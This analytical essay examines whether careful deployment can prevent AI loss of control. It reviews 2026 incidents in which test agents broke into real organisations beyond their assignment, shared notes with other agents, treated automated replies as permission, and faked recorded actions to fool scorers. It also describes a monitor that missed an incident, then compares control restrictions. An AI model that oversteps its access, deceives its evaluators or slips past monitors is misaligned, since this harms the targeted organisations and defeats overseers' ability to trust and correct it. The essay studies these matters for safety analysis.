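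Anthropic's cases don't fit the account perfectly either, though they fit it better. The company mistakenly gave Claude internet access, but nobody gave it access to the organisations' systems. Claude broke into those using basic, well-known methods. The internet connection was dangerous because of what Claude tended to do, and should have been harmless with a cautious agent.

Both companies have examined whether their usual safeguards would have helped. In a test created after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The hacking filters that Anthropic uses with its model Claude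 Fable 5 would have blocked the company's three main incidents.

These estimates suggest that the setting matters a great deal, but the companies made them after the incidents, when they knew what to look for. They also don't show that every kind of monitoring works. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

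The companies had a good reason to leave some safeguards off, because they can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. The lack of monitoring is harder to defend, because monitoring doesn't prevent that measurement, at least until somebody intervenes.

### How far to trust the evidence

Hacking tests are a poor guide to ordinary use because they reward agents for getting around obstacles, and the companies ran them with fewer safeguards than customers get. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack, which seems reasonable for its own cases. At OpenAI, however, the first attempt to get around a restriction came from an agent filling in a spreadsheet, and the first note to other agents came from one that needed a file about proteins. Neither task involved hacking, but as in the later exercises, the agent couldn't complete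 the task with the access it had.

The damage was also limited. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products, and people eventually shut the agents out or switched them off. As the companies describe them, the incidents appear to be at most what Stix and colleagues call deviations. Under that scheme they probably don't count as loss of control, though they could be early signs of it.

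Most of the evidence comes from the companies whose agents caused the harm. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the main exception, and it depended heavily on OpenAI. Three investigators spent six days at the company's offices. Their only payment was free use of OpenAI's models, which they estimate was worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the period they could examine, which excluded the first signs in May and the later break-in at the company itself. It could also remove confidential information from the report, though the investigators said it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

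The agents' records were so long that the investigators had to use AI agents to read most of them. The AI agents they used ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that the model made errors and was often biased in favor of the agent whose record it was reading. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

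The records may not be entirely accurate either. In about 7% of the records METR examined, agents had faked some of the recorded actions. All the examples it found were small trials, apparently meant to fool the automated scorer rather than people. A more extensive or more skilful fake would have been harder to find.

Companies may also keep incidents to themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki earlier in the year, in an incident much like the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees. If the employees are right, the published cases may be only those that outsiders discovered or that companies chose to reveal.

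Public reports are also biased in the other direction. Companies have little reason to announce that an agent obeyed a restriction, so the public sees the failures without knowing how many tests went well. Anthropic reported that its first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six were attempts at the same exercise, so the danger was concentrated in a few badly prepared exercises. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found no other case as serious as the four cases it had already identified.

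Serious incidents therefore seem to have been very rare at Anthropic. But most of those records come from work in which the agent had no access to anything it could harm, so they don't show how often an agent would behave well when it could do harm. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 exercise as a simulation, the model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models wrote that they were in a simulation, which this time was true.

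### Ordinary security failures or warnings?

Ordinary security mistakes can explain much of what happened, without any special theory about AI. People connected machines to the internet by mistake, gave out logins too freely and didn't follow up alerts, as they do in many organisations. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in the company's monitoring and governance.

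On this reading, the agents' intentions matter little. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). He thought it was finding out, fairly cautiously, what it could do. METR later found that many agents knew they were outside their assignment, which makes that description look too mild. But METR's findings support the basic point that the agents were trying to pass a test, not to hurt Hugging Face.

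OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" that showed what highly capable agents can now do without proper safeguards. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the attack was a failure of alignment as much as of security. One of the outside investigators, in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last one before something worse.

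After the first announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler argued more cautiously that two disclosures in nine days don't establish a pattern across the industry, but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical. More cases have emerged since, including the one at the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic's fourth. Several involve the same few models and the same kind of test, so they add less evidence of a pattern than the same number of unrelated cases would.

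The two readings rest on mostly the same facts but lead to different expectations. If the incidents were ordinary security failures, sealed test environments and faster responses should prevent most future ones, even as models improve. If they were warnings about the agents, each repair may last only until a more capable agent finds a way around it.

OpenAI's experience in July supports the second reading, since its repairs held for only about a day. The cooperation between agents also supports it, because an ordinary intruder who gets stuck doesn't usually find hundreds of others who will share their work and take on part of the job. Anthropic's cases support the first reading better, because none of its models had to escape from anything and a simple check of the connection would have prevented the harm. The September case at OpenAI fits neither reading well. It began with a configuration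 error, a very ordinary mistake, but it happened after the company had tightened its controls.

Even on the second reading, it is unclear how serious a warning these cases are. The agents broke rules to pass tests, and nobody has shown that they had any larger aim. In its own incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to avoid oversight. The agents at OpenAI tried to fake their records, which shows that they were willing to deceive an automated judge, but they might or might not be willing to deceive people.

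The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations into whether an agent would have done something worse in different circumstances, and whether it had learned to misbehave in particular training runs. METR's work at OpenAI covered neither question. METR has since agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents.

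## Is careful deployment enough, or does the danger lie in the system itself?

Even before the incidents of 2026, researchers disagreed about how much careful deployment could achieve. Some think people can manage the danger by limiting the power they give to AI systems. Others think no amount of careful handling will help once somebody has built a capable enough system.

### Limiting the power people give to AI

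In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for limiting AI's power. They expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that a very capable system will become powerful, so they concentrate on giving it good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep it from gaining that power. They think AI's risks come mainly from deployment rather than development.

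Narayanan and Kapoor base their view on how organisations adopt technology. A system has to do well at less important decisions before anyone lets it make important ones. Suppose a robot told to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would switch it off and redesign it, so a robot like that would never get to run a factory. They accept that training an agent to maximise a single objective over a long period, as in Cohen's argument, often produces misaligned behaviour, but they expect such agents to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world.

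Like Branwen, they don't expect a person to approve every action, because the person would start approving actions without checking them or the company would lose out to a less careful rival. They prefer methods engineers already use elsewhere, such as audits, live monitoring, reversible actions, and circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold. Financial markets added new circuit breakers after the 2010 Flash Crash, in which automated trading probably played a part.

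Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that carelessness is often bad for business. Among companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. But a crash is easy to trace to the car. They contrast this with social media, where harm is hard to trace to a product and neither markets nor regulators have done enough. Harm from AI agents could also be hard to trace. The companies that Claude broke into hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them.

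Gradual adoption protects people only if good behaviour in small jobs predicts good behaviour in large ones. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples shows how this can fail. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in real use. This failure involved no deception by the tool. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. Narayanan and Kapoor treat systems that deliberately deceive their testers as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can look inside a model and that better AI also helps people detect deception. They may be right, but their approach requires detection to keep pace with deception.

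They acknowledge some exceptions. One company's agent might control so many devices that its failure would cause a catastrophe before the market could punish anyone, or a small company's agent might escape and copy itself. They leave out military AI, which matters because two of the 12 concrete scenarios that Stix and colleagues found were in military settings.

One company's careful deployment also doesn't restrain other deployers. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that restricting the release of AI models gains a few months at most, because models that anyone can download are only that far behind the best ones. They are writing about criminals and other people who misuse AI, but the same delay limits what a careful company can achieve, since somebody else may be running a similar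 agent without restrictions a few months later. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want hospitals, power grids and small businesses to become better at withstanding attacks from any source, which means that much of the protection has to come from people who never deployed the agent.

### Why a box might not hold

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the fatal step comes before deployment, when the system is built. They argue that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the book's online material, gives two separate reasons for thinking that confinement won't save us.

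One worry is that developers won't try very hard to deploy AI carefully. Yudkowsky and Soares remember sceptics saying, fifteen years earlier, that nobody would be dumb enough to give an AI much freedom. By 2025, companies were training AI systems on computers connected to the internet and letting them run code, and smaller companies were connecting new models to every tool they could. Practice since then has been mixed. OpenAI barred internet access when it resumed training in October 2026. But according to the *Incident Report* (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which looks for dangers in AI before they reach the public, the institute had deliberately given its test agents access to the open internet.

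The other reason applies even to careful developers. They could bury the computers under a dozen metres of concrete, but the AI would then be useless as well as safe. To get a new technology out of it, people have to act on what it tells them. Suppose it can talk only to one person, Alice. If it designs a machine that no human could have designed, Alice has to carry out many steps that she doesn't fully understand, and the AI can act through her. Yudkowsky thinks a clever enough AI could also persuade Alice to let it out, but the risk exists even if it couldn't.

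The argument works only if Alice cannot check the AI's work, and some results are much easier to check than to find. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that engineers already use formal verification to prove that code written by AI meets its specification. The specification may still be wrong, and nobody can verify a new drug this way. Even so, a system can do far more useful work than a block of concrete without being a machine that nobody understands, and Cohen's sealed room would allow some of that work. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that companies want much more than that, but then the problem is again what people choose to do.

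Like Cohen, they don't think an off switch would help, because a clever enough system would already be running somewhere else. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, they add that companies that saw AI systems planning to steal their own weights found reasons to dismiss each case, such as that the system was too incompetent to succeed or the test was too contrived.

The claim that building the system is fatal has conditions too. According to one sympathetic *Book Review*, everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like present conditions, using anything close to current techniques. The reviewer would add "probably". A more critical review in Lawfare argues that the thesis depends on questions the book doesn't settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

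Deployment matters most to the question of whether AI could overthrow humanity, because deployers and defenders can put obstacles in a system's way. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind a system capable enough to get past those obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor don't accept that the idea of such a system makes sense. They argue that AI won't be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people using AI. For example, they predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests. The two sides are therefore largely giving advice about different systems.

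### Restrictions that wear away

Stix and colleagues, at Apollo Research, take a position in between. They recommend restricting an agent's context, affordances and permissions today, but they don't expect the restrictions to last. In outline, they argue that:

1. AI systems will continue to become more capable, including in ways that could help them escape control.
2. People will gradually give them wider access and more important jobs, because restrictions make them less useful and competitors won't wait.
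3. Eventually some system will have everything it needs to cause loss of control, or be able to get it. They call this a *state of vulnerability*.
4. Misalignment or a *pure malfunction* could then start the disaster. A pure malfunction is an error without a wrong goal behind it. When users asked some older GPT models about one very rare string of letters, for example, the models explained the word "distribute" instead.
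5. Nobody can guarantee that neither will ever happen, so most paths from a state of vulnerability end in loss of control.

By loss of control they mean the bounded and strict kinds, not mere deviations.

The early steps are plausible, though people can also tighten restrictions, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. AISI's experience suggests that a state of vulnerability could arise even if nobody loosens restrictions, because more capable agents can do more with the same permissions. AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

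The last step is much weaker. Stix and colleagues draw the possible futures as a branching diagram and note that only a small minority of paths stay safe. They describe this part as speculation and don't put probabilities on the branches. Counting the branches doesn't show how likely each one is, just as counting harmless states didn't show whether an agent would avoid shutdown.

Their categories also make safety look rarer than it is. When a system is in a position to cause a disaster but hasn't done so, they call this "suspended" loss of control and put it on the unsafe side of their diagram, even if safeguards are holding the system back. By their definition, the disaster will still happen at some point. Yet they recommend keeping loss of control suspended forever, which makes sense only if the disaster need never happen. If the safeguards always worked, the world would look safe to everyone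 living in it but would still fall on the unsafe side of the diagram.

Another difficulty is that most malfunctions are harmless. Stix and colleagues are probably right that no system will run for years without a malfunction, but that doesn't mean one will cause a catastrophe. A model that explains the wrong word isn't thereby likely to take over a power grid. A plane can lose an engine and still land, because engineers expected engines to fail. A pure malfunction in a system running a power grid could do great damage, but it wouldn't produce a long-term plan to defeat the people trying to repair the system.

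The argument also depends on what "eventually" means. Suppose a vulnerable system has a 1% chance each year of a malfunction that causes loss of control. The chance of at least one such malfunction is about 10% over ten years and 63% over a hundred. With a hundred such systems that fail independently, it is 63% in a single year. If the yearly risk stays constant, loss of control eventually becomes almost certain. But if better safeguards halved the risk every year, starting at 1%, the total chance for one system would stay below 2%. Stix and colleagues give no reason to think that the risk can't fall like this, although more systems and wider access would raise it.

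The argument gets from "nobody can rule it out" to "it will happen" by applying the precautionary principle, that since we can't prove we are safe, we should assume we aren't. This may be a sensible rule for somebody deciding whether to connect an agent to the power grid, but it isn't evidence that a disaster will follow. The argument is still useful for showing that a change to a model, its job or its access can change the risk, so a safety check from last year may not apply today.

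### Accidents without a decision to deploy

A system can get out during training or testing and start to affect the world before anyone has approved it, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Carlsmith calls this *unintentional deployment*. Debates about careful deployment tend to assume instead that somebody decides to deploy the system.

Unintentional deployment is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They expect people to trust a system with large jobs only after it has done well in small ones, but a system that escapes from a test skips that process. It also supports part of Yudkowsky and Soares' case, because the danger can begin once the system exists and is running. Care can still help, but it has to start earlier, with the computers on which people train and test the system. People can prevent unintentional deployment if they can make those computers secure enough.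 Otherwise, the only careful choice is not to build the system.

Engineers who study accidents have a different objection to asking whether the system or its deployment is to blame. An accident can happen even if every part does what its designers intended. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply a method from industries in which failures can kill people. The analyst starts with the losses people want to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. The analyst then maps the whole control structure, including whoever makes the decisions, what they believe is happening, the means by which they act, the sensors that report back, and any delays.

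Suppose the shop's agent has to order 100 umbrellas whenever fewer than 50 are left, and the warehouse updates its stock count every three days. The count shows 40 left, so the agent orders 100. The count is the same on the next two days, and the agent orders another 100 each time. The agent followed its rule, the warehouse kept to its schedule and the bank made payments that the owner had authorised, but the shop now has 300 umbrellas on the way. A better model, or an owner who checked the orders every evening, might have caught the problem. A more frequent stock count would have prevented it.

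This conflicts with Apollo's view that loss of control is implausible without a malfunction. Stix and colleagues could reply that the agent was misaligned, since the owner didn't want 300 umbrellas. But if every unwanted result counts as misalignment, the term covers nearly all accidents and no longer identifies a separate cause.

AISI's account of its July incident resembles an analysis of a control structure. The agent was persistent, the task was hard, and some of the instructions wrongly suggested that it couldn't be solved within the rules. The agent had open access to the internet, and nobody had told it to leave real people alone. AISI found the problem only afterwards, through its general security monitoring, because it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Several of these faults were in the deployment, but the persistence was a trait of the agent itself.

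But the engineering approach can't settle the disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares. Barrett and colleagues set alignment aside and don't ask whether people should build or deploy more capable systems. They examine a simple arrangement with one controller and leave open whether the method would work for superintelligence. A superhuman agent might change the control structure while people were still analysing it.

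### The same test with different models

If deployment were all that mattered, different models should behave alike in the same setting. AISI has published three comparisons that bear on this. The first comes from the incident in July, when it ran hacking exercises 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused.

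Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports on September tests run on a simulated internet. A supply-chain attack hides malicious code in software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) covers a December test in which models had to take control of a simulated, well-defended company network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs for the December test.

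| What AISI counted | Internet access | Safeguards | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| July: runs with unauthorised actions against real targets | Live | Hacking filters off | Claude Mythos 5: 9 of 43; GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 of 35; five other models: 0 of 44 |
| September: runs with a complete supply-chain attack outside the permitted area | Simulated | Hacking filters off | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 6.3%; GPT-5.5: none |
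| December: runs in which the model took control of the network, as instructed | None | Off | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

Only the July figures involve real targets. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had switched off the filters and provided an open internet connection. That setup explains how the attacks were possible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the models in the other 112 runs also had the connection and made no such attacks.

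Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%, but the difference is less certain than these figures suggest because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity. The faulty instructions may also have affected one model more than another, though they don't explain every case. In some runs the agent went out of bounds even though it had what it needed to solve the exercise properly. The five models that stayed in bounds may have been too weak to try going out of them.

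The agents also had some guidance about where to stop. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits. AISI acknowledges that the instructions didn't mention the internet or deceiving people.

In the September tests, Astra completed attacks nearly five times as often as Sol. The published results don't include the number of runs, but the percentages would fit, for example, 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each. In that case, Astra's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 43%, and Sol's from 2% to 17%, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain the gap. Some of the gap could reflect skill, since a weaker model might start an attack and fail to finish it. But AISI also found that Astra carried out various kinds of unauthorised attack activity more often than the two older models.

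Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automatic. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. After that, Astra completed attacks on simulated internet targets only occasionally, so the clearer limits seem to have helped without solving the problem. The models may have behaved differently because they suspected they were in a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation of these results.

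AISI told the models to take over the network in the December test, so the test measured their ability to do so rather than their tendency to. The test is relevant because Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable system to obtain access that nobody gave it. The two Astra models started without any login details, and AISI hadn't planted a route for them to find. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing. But a mistake in the set-up gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, and no security team was watching for them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

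These comparisons are good evidence that the model matters, but they don't show that it matters more than the setting, because AISI held the setting roughly constant. In OpenAI's own test after the Hugging Face attack, changing the setting could reduce a model's tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold, a much bigger difference than AISI found between Astra and Sol. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because they come from different tests and measure different things. OpenAI also compared a stripped-down research set-up with a finished product, and settings that were more alike would have produced a smaller difference.

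### In what sense is deployment decisive?

Deployment could be decisive in any of three senses, and the three positions give different answers:

| Position | Does catastrophe require deployment? | Does it explain most of the difference in outcomes? | Is it the easiest thing to change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Yes | Yes, because people decide how much power a system gets | Yes |
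| Yudkowsky and Soares | Only if running the system on a networked computer counts | No, because a superhuman system would get around the limits | No, because any useful work gives it a way to act |
| Stix and colleagues | Yes, together with misalignment or a malfunction | They leave open how much depends on the system | Yes for now, but it will get harder |

The substantive disagreement is about how much of the outcome deployment explains, since whether catastrophe requires deployment is mostly a matter of definition. The answer probably changes as systems become more capable. If the shop's agent can't break into anything, it has only the access the owner gives it. If it is as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra, it can also get into any poorly defended system it can reach. The owner's choices then explain less of what happens, unless the owner's safeguards and other people's defences improve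 as well.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore seem roughly right about agents that can't get past the limits people set for them, but Yudkowsky and Soares' conclusion becomes more plausible for agents that can and that also have harmful goals. Neither pair has shown how capable a system would have to be before limits stopped working, or whether defences could keep up. An experiment that varied both the model and the restrictions would help. If the same restrictions cut harmful behaviour a hundredfold in a weak model but only by half in a much stronger one, that would be good evidence that careful deployment was ceasing to be enough.

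## Which restrictions do the arguments imply?

An argument that AI will escape human control works only if all of its premises are true, so people can block it by making one of them false. Each restriction below targets a different premise.

| Premise | Restriction that removes it | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gains from plans that pay off far in the future | Short planning horizons and tasks with a clear end | Poor results in work that takes a long time to pay off | Developers can't easily check how far ahead a trained system plans |
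| The agent can reach what it needs to do great harm | Least privilege: only the access the task needs | More setting up, and more tasks the agent can't finish | A capable agent may get further access by itself |
| A single failure can cause a catastrophe | No deployment in the highest-stakes settings | No help from AI where it might do the most good | An agent deployed elsewhere might break in |
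| Harmful actions take effect before anybody can object | Human approval of consequential actions | Delay and staff time | People may approve what they don't understand |
| The agent acts alone for long enough to carry out a plan | A limit on autonomous operation | Frequent interruptions | The number of actions is a crude measure of danger |
| The system chooses its outputs to achieve a goal | Non-agentic systems, which only predict | Somebody else has to act on the predictions | Anyone can build an agent around a good predictor |
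| Somebody builds a capable long-term planning agent | A ban on building one | The benefits of safe planners as well as dangerous ones | Hard to define and enforce |

### Shorter plans and smaller tasks

An agent with a short horizon has little reason to invest in gaining power. Suppose, with invented figures, that the shop's agent could break into a supplier's ordering system. Preparing would take ten days and cost £10 a day in lost sales, and afterwards the agent could make an extra £20 a day. An agent that counts only the next 14 days would expect to lose £100 and gain £80, so it would leave the supplier alone. If it counted the next 30 days, the expected gain would rise to £400, which would give it a reason to break in.

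But the agent with the 14-day horizon would also reject an honest advertising campaign with the same costs and returns. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to limit an agent, including a short horizon, narrow knowledge and a narrow range of actions. All of these make an agent less useful. For instance, Cohen acknowledged on the Center for AI Policy podcast in 2024 that the agent in his sealed room couldn't deal quickly with the outside economy.

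An agent may plan beyond its time limit. If the owner stops it every Friday, it may still act to increase next month's profits, and it could leave a program running or write instructions for its next session. OpenAI's agents left notes for one another during training, so separate runs don't always stay separate. To prevent this kind of planning, the developer would have to make sure that later results never affect the agent's reward, and delete anything one session could pass to the next. Even then, the developer would know what the training had rewarded but not how far ahead the resulting system plans.

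### Less access, and none where failure would be worst

Least privilege is an old principle in computer security. Stix and colleagues apply it to agents by asking whether the task needs each affordance and which permissions would rule out harmful uses of that affordance. Read-only access to OpenAI's software library would have removed the easiest way for the company's agents to leave messages in July, although some agents later found ways to break in.

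People can also undo the restriction themselves. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems may manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more access. It may therefore help to leave decisions about access to someone who isn't waiting for the agent to finish.

Least privilege makes harm less likely, but in some settings even a small chance of harm is too high. If a failure could kill a million people, a yearly chance of one in 10,000 means 100 expected deaths a year. That is the reason to keep agents out of the highest-stakes settings altogether. Deployers also have to consider how one failure could spread to connected systems. Stix and colleagues recommend working through possible chains of failure beforehand and having people attack the system to look for others.

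It is easy to agree that the use of AI should be restricted for nuclear weapons, but harder to decide which other uses are high-stakes enough to restrict. Stix and colleagues also count AI research and development as high-stakes, and Anthropic already uses its models for that.

### Human approval

In 1980, American computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and realised it was a false alarm. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to argue that people should keep the ability to say no.

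The people in that case could consult other warning systems, but somebody who approves an agent's actions may have only the agent's own account of what it is doing. Approval is most useful for actions that are hard to reverse and that a person can check independently, such as a large payment to a new supplier.

Choosing which actions to check is difficult too. Suppose one in 10,000 of an agent's actions is harmful, and a filter flags 99% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. For every 10,000 actions, a person would receive about 101 warnings, and only about one would be for a harmful action. Many people would stop reading the warnings carefully, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

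The approval also has to come from a person. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automated reply as permission. Software that blocks a payment until a named employee signs for it would prevent this, but it wouldn't address Cohen's objection that a very advanced agent could take only steps that look harmless.

### Limits on autonomous operation

Another way to deal with a harmful series of harmless-looking steps is to limit its length. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, points out that developers choose which actions an agent can take. They can leave out plainly dangerous ones, such as launching a nuclear weapon, which the United States and China have agreed AI systems shouldn't control. The remaining actions are ordinary, such as searching the web or writing a document, but thousands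 of them together could create a situation in which the next one is disastrous.

Engineers often try to keep a system out of states they have marked as unsafe. Osogami, a researcher at IBM, doubts that this would prevent human extinction, because nobody knows which states would lead to it and an agent can observe only a small part of the world. The agent's own actions are much easier to record.

In the simplest version of his proposal, people first gather evidence that all series of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk. They then let agents take T actions in a row, assuming that one more action won't change the risk much. Once they have enough evidence that T actions are also very safe, they can raise the limit again. An agent that reaches the limit has to stop or consult a person.

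Osogami intends this to be slow, and it could be extremely slow. If an agent completes n independent trials without a disaster, we can be 95% confident that the chance of disaster per trial is below about 3/n. Showing in this way that the chance is under one in a million would take about three million trials without a disaster at every length. Developers also couldn't test every possible series of actions, since ten possible actions can form 1,000 series of three and 100 billion billion series of 20. The evidence would therefore cover only what agents had tended to do so far, and Osogami warns that an agent might behave well until a certain date and then stop.

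A limit on actions also depends on what counts as an action. Osogami suggests counting only actions that affect the outside world, and giving agents that work together a shared limit. He admits that he has no solution for agents that end up cooperating by chance. An agent with permission to run code can also put a million operations into one program and run it as a single action. Osogami would probably answer that people shouldn't deploy an agent unless they can be sure that each of its permitted actions is safe, a standard many coding agents would not meet.

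A developer or deployer would have to tell a regulator which actions the agent could take, how long it could act alone and why any shorter series of actions was safe. Osogami suggests that the agent could count its own actions and shut itself down at the limit, but he treats reliable stopping as an open question. Having separate software do the counting seems safer.

Mitchell and colleagues would forbid one kind of ability instead of setting a number. They worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked the following year. They describe five levels of autonomy:

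| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | How the whole program runs |
| Router | Which of several set paths to follow | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and with what settings | Which functions the program carries out |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
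| Fully autonomous agent | All of this, and it writes and runs new code | Nothing |

They want nobody to develop fully autonomous agents. They base this on a review of what researchers, companies and journalists had written about agents. Most risks, including those to safety and privacy, grew with the level of autonomy. Some benefits grew too, such as help with a wider range of tasks, but they found no clear benefit in giving up control completely. The review doesn't measure how often harm occurs at each level. In response to the hope that fully autonomous AI could help solve climate change or hunger, they argue that people should keep some control over even the most general AI.

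Their line is unclear because they define full autonomy in two ways. In their table of levels, any model that writes and runs new code is fully autonomous. But they also define full autonomy as writing and running code beyond limits that people set beforehand, and a coding agent on a sealed computer wouldn't meet that definition. The second definition seems more sensible, but it means that whether an agent counts as fully autonomous depends on whether the limits hold. OpenAI's agents started inside such limits in July and became fully autonomous, in this sense, by breaking out.

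### Systems that only predict

The restrictions described so far put limits on a goal-seeking system. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would rather build a system without goals, which he and his colleagues, including Cohen, called *Scientist AI* in a 2025 proposal. It would develop theories to explain what it observes and use them to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. A Scientist AI would estimate the likely effects of an action that somebody else proposed, whereas Karnofsky's tool works out the best action itself and leaves a person to take it.

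Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that Bengio launched a non-profit called LawZero in June 2025 to build such a system. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact design and a mathematical argument for its safety.

Before training, software would label most of the text as things people have said. As *AI Safety* (2026) explains, if a company states that its product is safe, the system learns only that the company said so. Similarly, a text by somebody who wants power would be evidence about that person, not an example to imitate.

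The training would then reward the system only for explaining a fixed set of data, not for what happens after it gives an answer. Bengio and colleagues call this *consequence invariance*. Suppose the system predicts that a bank will fail, and the bank fails because customers hear the prediction and withdraw their money. The training does not reward the system for being right, so it does not encourage the system to make self-fulfilling predictions.

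A Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for agents. Let p be the chance of some harm if the agent goes ahead and q the chance if it doesn't. The guardrail blocks the action when

log(p/(1 − p)) − log(q/(1 − q)) > α

where α is a limit that people choose. For example, if installing a software update raises the chance of a serious failure from 0.1% to 1%, it multiplies the odds by about ten. A limit equivalent to multiplying the odds by five would block it.

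The safety argument is about the chance that training accidentally produces a predictor with a harmful hidden goal:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If all possible predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. With invented figures, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many false answers that fit together, or a few very large errors. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards that kind of coordination. Both are arguments about how training should behave, and the bound is reliable only if they are right.

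The argument also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, agents that people build around the predictor, or several predictors working together. Bengio and colleagues accept that the system might have beliefs it can't put into words, which its explanations would omit. They specify what the labelling software has to achieve but don't provide a finished program.

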